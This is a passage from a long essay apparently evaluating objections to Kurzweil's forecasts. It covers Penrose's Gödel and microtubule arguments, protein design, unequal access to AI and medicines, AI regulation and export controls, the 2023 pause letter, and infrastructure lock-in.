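Kurzweil accepts that a win would not show that the computer was conscious. At MIT he distinguished apparent consciousness, which a machine needs to pass, from subjective experience, which he thinks no instrument can detect. In the chapter he predicts only that the vast majority of people will eventually believe that humanlike machines are conscious.

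Surveys do not show such a majority yet, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that about one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that two-thirds of the 300 Americans they surveyed rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience above the lowest possible score. In another survey that year, the median American adult gave a 30% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034.

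Specialists are also divided. In Fortune, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expected many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, insisted that they are not conscious and warned that believing they are would shake the foundations of society. Kurzweil's prediction had no date, so it could still come true. But it was about people's opinions, so even then Searle could still deny that the machines were conscious.

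### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The physicist Roger Penrose doubts that a computer can even imitate everything a mind does, which Searle was willing to grant. Kurzweil splits Penrose's case between two of the fourteen objections he addresses, the Church-Turing thesis and microtubules, although Penrose treats them as steps in one argument.

Penrose starts with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. He then supposes that some algorithm captures everything a mathematician can establish. If she can see that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, she can also see that its Gödel statement is true. But the algorithm cannot prove that statement, so it does not capture everything she can establish. Penrose concludes that mathematical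 insight is not computable.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that she can see the algorithm is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes, and nobody could read the full program of her own brain and confirm that it had no errors. Without that knowledge, she can say only that if the algorithm is sound, its Gödel statement is true, and a computer can prove that conditional too.

Kurzweil replies that people cannot solve every instance of an "unsolvable" problem either. They make educated guesses, and machines can do the same. That is correct, but he doesn't mention soundness, and his main example contains mistakes.

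The example is the busy beaver, a problem about Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The problem is to find the largest number of 1s that a machine with n internal states can write on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can find the answer for every n. Kurzweil gives 35 for six states, 22,961 for seven and about 10^43 for eight, and says a computer had helped to find the answer for ten.

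These are old lower bounds, which he mistook for exact values. A five-state machine found in 1989 writes 4,098 ones, so the answer for six states cannot be 35. Even the five-state case was not settled until 2024, when an online group of volunteers proved that 4,098 was the maximum. They wrote programs to show that the remaining machines never stop, and checked the whole proof by computer. No one was close to finding the ten-state answer. Kurzweil was right that computers help people with such problems, but he greatly overstated their progress.

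AI's recent record in mathematics is much better evidence for his side. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

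These models run on ordinary digital chips, so everything they do is computation. Their results show that finding deep new proofs does not require non-computable insight, which makes Penrose's conclusion less plausible as an account of how mathematicians work. The results do not refute his conclusion, because Penrose never denied that a program can in principle find any formal proof by trying every possible proof in turn. He claims that mathematicians can recognise truths beyond any given set of rules, and theorems proved within such rules cannot settle that.

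### Microtubules

If the brain does something non-computable, it needs physics that no computer can simulate. Penrose proposed that gravity makes quantum states collapse in a non-computable way. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

Kurzweil answers that there is little evidence for this, and that engineers can build quantum computers anyway. The second point doesn't address Penrose's claim, because an ordinary quantum computer, though much faster at some tasks, computes nothing that a Turing machine could not compute given enough time. Kurzweil's usual reply, that engineers can borrow whatever the brain uses, does address it, even if the brain relies on unusual physics. Searle had already conceded something similar, that a machine with the same causal powers as the brain could think.

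In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long delicate quantum states could survive in the warm, wet brain. He got between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, while neurons work over thousandths of a second or longer. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that he had modelled a different arrangement from theirs. They corrected the figure to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds and argued that shielding inside the cell could extend it to the timescale on which neurons work.

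Later experiments have given the theory some support but have not confirmed it. In 2024 one team found a collective quantum effect in the way microtubules absorb and emit ultraviolet light. Another gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but it doesn't show whether quantum effects are involved. Physicists under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for radiation that a simple version of gravity-driven collapse should produce, and did not find it. Nobody has yet shown a microtubule performing a quantum computation in a living neuron.

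Kurzweil also calculates what it would cost him if microtubules made neurons far more complex than he had assumed. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings of computing power to make up, a millionfold increase twenty, and a billionfold increase thirty. His delays are shorter than steady yearly doubling would give, because he expects doubling times to keep shrinking:

| Extra complexity | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2 years |
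|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 9 years | 10 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| 10^6 | 17 years | 20 years | 34 years | 40 years |
| 10^9 | 24 years | 30 years | 51 years | 60 years |

The 1.7-year column uses Epoch AI's measurement for recent AI chips, which roughly doubles Kurzweil's delays. The calculation also treats microtubules only as extra complexity. If Penrose were right that their physics is not computable, no number of doublings would be enough.

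### Dembski's first person

William Dembski claims more broadly that no arrangement of matter can account for a mind. He argues that people long for freedom, immortality and God, and that matter can neither satisfy nor explain these longings. Kurzweil answers with what he calls "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of matter and energy, and that the pattern is more important than the material. He argues that a machine with an equally rich pattern could have aspirations too.

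Dembski replied in *The Primacy of the First Person* (2002) that Kurzweil already had it, since it was the "I" that wanted some. Dembski argued that a pattern means something only when someone interprets it, as a book informs only when someone reads it, and that the first person disappears if the interpreter is just another pattern. He also denied that matching every brain state to a computer state would give the computer the same abilities. Written words can match spoken words one for one, but this does not explain how either communicates.

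That is a real difficulty for patternism, which does not explain why any pattern should have a point of view. But if a brain needs an interpreter before it can think, we also need to know how the interpreter thinks, and Dembski does not explain this. His practical evidence has aged badly. He had found no neural network or evolutionary program that could understand language above the level of a three-year-old, and language models now do so easily.

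Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 was about protecting the human person in the age of AI. That October, he told scientists that giving AI systems legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility.

### Denton and the folding of proteins

Michael Denton argued that an organism's parts exist only within the whole, so engineers cannot specify the organism piece by piece. His example was proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. In 2002 nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Kurzweil replied that modeling the forces between atoms would take about 10^14 calculations per second, and that IBM's latest supercomputer was nearly fast enough. Denton told Kurzweil that a solution might be a decade away.

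Predicting the folded shapes of proteins took somewhat longer than Kurzweil expected, and the breakthrough used a different method. By 2011 a specialised supercomputer had simulated the folding of twelve small proteins from the forces between their atoms. But the general breakthrough was AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020. Its neural network learned from about 170,000 known structures and from comparisons of related proteins across species. It often predicts the final shape about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it, without simulating how the protein folds. Kurzweil was wrong about the method for this problem, though he had told Denton that engineers could use self-organizing methods to handle a whole design at once.

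AI can now design new proteins as well. In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs worked. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

Designing a whole genome is a harder test of holism. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a model trained on DNA to write genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Several of the virus's genes overlap, so a change to one can alter another, the kind of dependence Denton had in mind. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. But these viruses can copy themselves only inside a living bacterium, so they still depend on a whole organism that nobody built.

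## Unequal access, regulation and old infrastructure

The remaining three objections would matter even if engineers solved every technical problem. Intelligent machines might benefit only the rich, governments might restrict them, or old infrastructure might prevent their adoption.

### From costly phones to free chatbots

Lanier feared that technology would widen the gap between the very rich and everyone else so much that, by the middle of this century, the two might hardly look like one species. Kurzweil replied that information technologies become cheap too quickly for that to happen. A new product is at first expensive and works badly. Next it works better but is still expensive, then it works well at a low price, and finally it works extremely well and costs almost nothing. He placed the mobile phone of 2005 between the last two stages. He recalled that ten years earlier, a portable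 phone in a film showed that the character was rich or powerful.

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the lag between the first wealthy buyers and almost everyone else at about ten years. He expected it to fall to five years by about 2015, and to two or three by about 2025.

Phones did become cheap, but they took much longer than ten years to reach the poor. Motorola began selling the first handheld mobile phone in 1983, for $3,995. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over now own a mobile phone, but only 57% do in low-income countries. Two billion people are still offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones.

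At least seven in eight of those two billion people offline live within range of a 3G or better mobile network, since such networks reach 97% of the world's population and 76% of people use the internet. Price still stops many of them from connecting. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual target for affordability.

AI chatbots skipped Kurzweil's expensive stage, since OpenAI offered ChatGPT free from its release in November 2022. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counted more than 1.2 billion users of AI tools in under three years, a faster spread than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. Even so, most people do not use them. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used generative AI, based on the company's own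 usage data with adjustments for each country. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the figures for the following quarter:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

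The worldwide figure for the last period was 18.8%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, so Kurzweil's forecast of two or three years was far too short.

The widening gap is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it looks. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups of countries over the year, so the ratio between them hardly changed. If poorer countries follow the same S-curve a few years later, the gap in percentage points will widen before it narrows. But at its recent pace, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level.

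Internet access explains much of the difference in AI use between the Global North and South. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people who are online, roughly 31% use AI in the North and 23% in the South. Microsoft also links rapid growth in AI use in South Korea and Japan to models that work better in Korean and Japanese, which fits Kurzweil's idea that products spread once they work well.

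Even universal access might not bring equal benefits. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found in 2018 that new technologies were reaching poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap in how intensively countries used them had grown. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that many countries lack the reliable electricity, skills and institutions needed to turn access to AI into higher productivity.

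People who pay also get better models. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription for its strongest models and heavier use. Any given level of ability soon becomes much cheaper, as Kurzweil expected, but by then the people who can pay have something better. When the goal is to be ahead of others, as in business or politics, cheap access to last year's model does not remove the advantage that worried Lanier.

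### Medicines

Kurzweil calls drugs "essentially an information technology" and says their price-performance doubles every year. His example is HIV treatment, which once cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year but was approaching $100 in poor countries.

Prices have fallen further since, but they have not halved at a steady rate. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000. Most of the fall came in one step, when generic manufacturers began to compete, and in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a year's treatment for $350. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries, was paying less than $45. From 2001 to 2023 the price halved about once every seven years, although the drugs also got better.

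Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year to prevent HIV, shows how much patents and licences can affect a drug's price. Its American list price in 2025 was about $28,000 a year. That September, two Indian companies agreed to sell generic versions of the same drug for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries, starting in 2027.

New drugs have become much more expensive to develop. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline stopped around 2010, and a later analysis that Scannell co-wrote found some recovery by 2018. But Deloitte's estimate of the average cost of developing a drug at large companies rose from about $1.2 billion in 2010 to $2.2 billion in 2024.

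DNA sequencing, which Kurzweil lists beside drugs, did improve as fast as he described. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving roughly every fourteen months. But drug developers must also test their drugs in people for months or years, and cheaper sequencing does little to shorten those trials. The first approved CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for sickle-cell disease, went on sale in the United States in 2023 at $2.2 million per patient.

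### Income and ownership

Kurzweil argues that inequality was already falling and cites the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin, whose work he took from a David Brooks column in The New York Times. The column reported the main result correctly. Sala-i-Martin estimated individual incomes worldwide and found that eight measures of inequality all fell during the 1980s and 1990s, mainly because Asian countries, above all China, were catching up with richer ones. Inequality within countries rose slightly over the same period.

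Later research shows the same split, with a larger rise within countries. The World Inequality Report 2022 compared the average income of the richest tenth with that of the poorest half. Worldwide, the ratio fell from about 53 in 1980 to 38 in 2020, while within countries it rose from 8.5 to 15. Wealth is far more concentrated than income. According to the World Inequality Report 2026, the richest tenth own three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%.

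Falling prices do not determine how income and ownership are distributed. If a machine takes over someone's job, the income from that work goes to the machine's owners or their customers, and a free chatbot does not replace the lost wage. Kurzweil answers the fear that poor people will be unable to afford the technology, but he says little about people who can afford it but have no work that anyone will pay them to do.

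Kurzweil also weakens his own reassurance about unequal access. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, had warned that most Americans would not accept an elite uploading itself into cyberspace. Kurzweil replies that the technology will not be limited to an elite, and adds that people with enhanced intelligence will win any debate about it because they will be better debaters. If so, even a lead of two or three years could give the first users lasting political power.

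### Stem cells and modified crops

Kurzweil says that regulation had not yet measurably affected the trends in his book, that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them, and that people innovate around the limits institutions impose. The first claim was fair for computing, but governments had rarely tried to slow computing down. His prediction leaves out the large effects rules can have without stopping a technology everywhere, such as delaying it for decades or keeping it out of a continent.

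His best example is stem cells. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. Kurzweil expected researchers to get around this by turning ordinary cells into other types. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka in Japan added four genes to mouse skin cells and made them behave much like embryonic stem cells. They did the same with human cells in 2007. They had chosen the four genes from 24 candidates, based largely on earlier work on embryonic stem cells, so their way around the restriction depended on the kind of research that the restriction had limited.

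Kurzweil's claims about genetically modified crops have held up less well. He wrote that most crops in the United States were already modified, which was true of soybeans, cotton and, narrowly, maize, but not of American crops as a whole. He also thought Europe was starting to accept them. Twenty years later, European farmers grow only one modified crop, a maize planted mainly in Spain and Portugal, although Europe imports large amounts of modified animal feed. China began approving modified maize for general planting only at the end of 2023.

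Golden rice had an even longer delay, with no totalitarian state involved. Scientists modified the rice to supply vitamin A and announced it in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

Kurzweil cited internet telephony as an example of innovation escaping its regulators, because it was getting around the rules for ordinary phone calls. That happened in much of the world. But a government can welcome one information technology and keep out another. The United Arab Emirates blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype for years, yet it had the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's figures, at 70%.

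### Rules for AI

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800, a version with slower links between chips, which it could sell there until the United States tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train a model that came close to the best American ones in December 2024. This supports Kurzweil's view that engineers work around obstacles, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said earlier that year that the shortage of chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

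The best Chinese models are still some months behind the American ones. Export controls on chips probably explain part of that gap, though American companies also spend far more. The controls have done little to reduce the total amount of AI computing in the world. As long as manufacturers can sell every advanced chip they make, a ban on sales to one country mostly sends the chips elsewhere.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. European rules have affected particular products but have not kept Europeans from using AI. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.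 In early 2026 Microsoft put AI use at 48% in Ireland and France and 44% in Spain, compared with 31% in the United States.

American state AI laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Neither law limits how powerful a model may be.

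The federal government went further in June 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

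Such rules do not slow the trend if they only delay every release by a fixed period. Suppose ability grows as 2^(t/T), where t is time and T is the doubling time. With a delay of d, the public sees 2^((t−d)/T), which is the same curve shifted to the right. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30-day wait would make the time horizon of public models about 17% shorter at any moment, but the horizon would still double every 3.6 months. To slow the growth, a rule would have to increase T, for example by limiting computing or research.

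No government has yet done that on a large scale, and METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown. So Kurzweil has been right about the trend so far, but governments have hardly tested his stronger claim that they could not stop it.

Kurzweil expected decentralized technology to let individuals bypass restrictions, but the most advanced AI depends on a few companies and very large data centers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. A few governments could therefore greatly slow the growth of computing if they agreed to, without becoming totalitarian.

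Getting countries to agree is the hard part, because the United States and China both want to lead in AI. Controls also become harder to enforce as methods improve and spread. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no government can recall every copy.

### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May.

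Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, explained why he had not signed the open letter calling for a pause. He thought the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and warned that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also thought a pause would hold back work in medicine, education and renewable energy. He said he took safety seriously, having helped write a set of AI principles at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. He wanted more tailored measures but did not name any.

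His complaint about vagueness was reasonable, but regulators soon began using the amount of computation used in training as a rough substitute. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025.

The danger of falling behind is a strong argument against a unilateral pause. It is weaker against the letter, which asked for a verifiable pause by all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the labs would not. Kurzweil could fairly doubt that this would happen, and no major lab announced a pause. But a pause could fail because rivals distrust one another even if governments had the power to enforce it.

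### Roads, power lines and the internet

Lanier and others cited transport, which had improved far more slowly than computing, as an example of how old infrastructure causes lock-in. Kurzweil answered in his 2001 essay that the internet also needs a huge infrastructure but keeps growing. He said transport had levelled off because communication was meeting many of the needs that people once had to travel for.

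The internet is a poorer example than he thought. Every device on it needs a numerical address, and engineers knew by the 1990s that the original system, IPv4, would run out of addresses. They published its replacement, IPv6, in 1998. The central pool of IPv4 addresses was empty by 2011, but only around half of Google's users connect through IPv6 today. The two systems are not directly compatible, so network owners kept the old one going by letting many devices share an address. The internet grew enormously while relying on an outdated address system, so lock-in can be real without stopping growth.

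Video calls have replaced some travel. Americans now work from home on about a quarter of paid workdays, up from about 7% in 2019. But airlines carried close to 5 billion passengers in 2025, up from about 2 billion in 2005, so communication has not satisfied the demand for transport.

In the chapter, Kurzweil added a second answer, that nanotechnology would let people make almost any product from cheap materials and information, and that energy and transport would then improve as fast as computing. He imagined small, inexpensive flying machines delivering packages within hours and larger ones carrying people. Nobody has developed the molecular manufacturing this requires. The American company Zipline had made more than a million drone deliveries by 2024, but its drones use ordinary motors and batteries.

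Electric cars show how long even a clearly better technology takes to replace an old one. Battery prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2010, halving about every four years, and about a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids. But such cars made up only about 4% of those on the road at the end of 2024. A car lasts fifteen years or more, so existing cars are replaced slowly.

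Power grids now cause the same kind of delay for AI. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that new American power plants also face long delays. Those completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two for those completed in 2008.

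Some companies have bypassed the grid, as Kurzweil would expect. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in Memphis about four months after starting work on it, and powered it partly with gas turbines brought in on trailers. The company ran the turbines before it had air-quality permits, which led to a dispute with local residents and environmental groups. Other companies soon ordered turbines too, and buyers of large ones now wait years for delivery.
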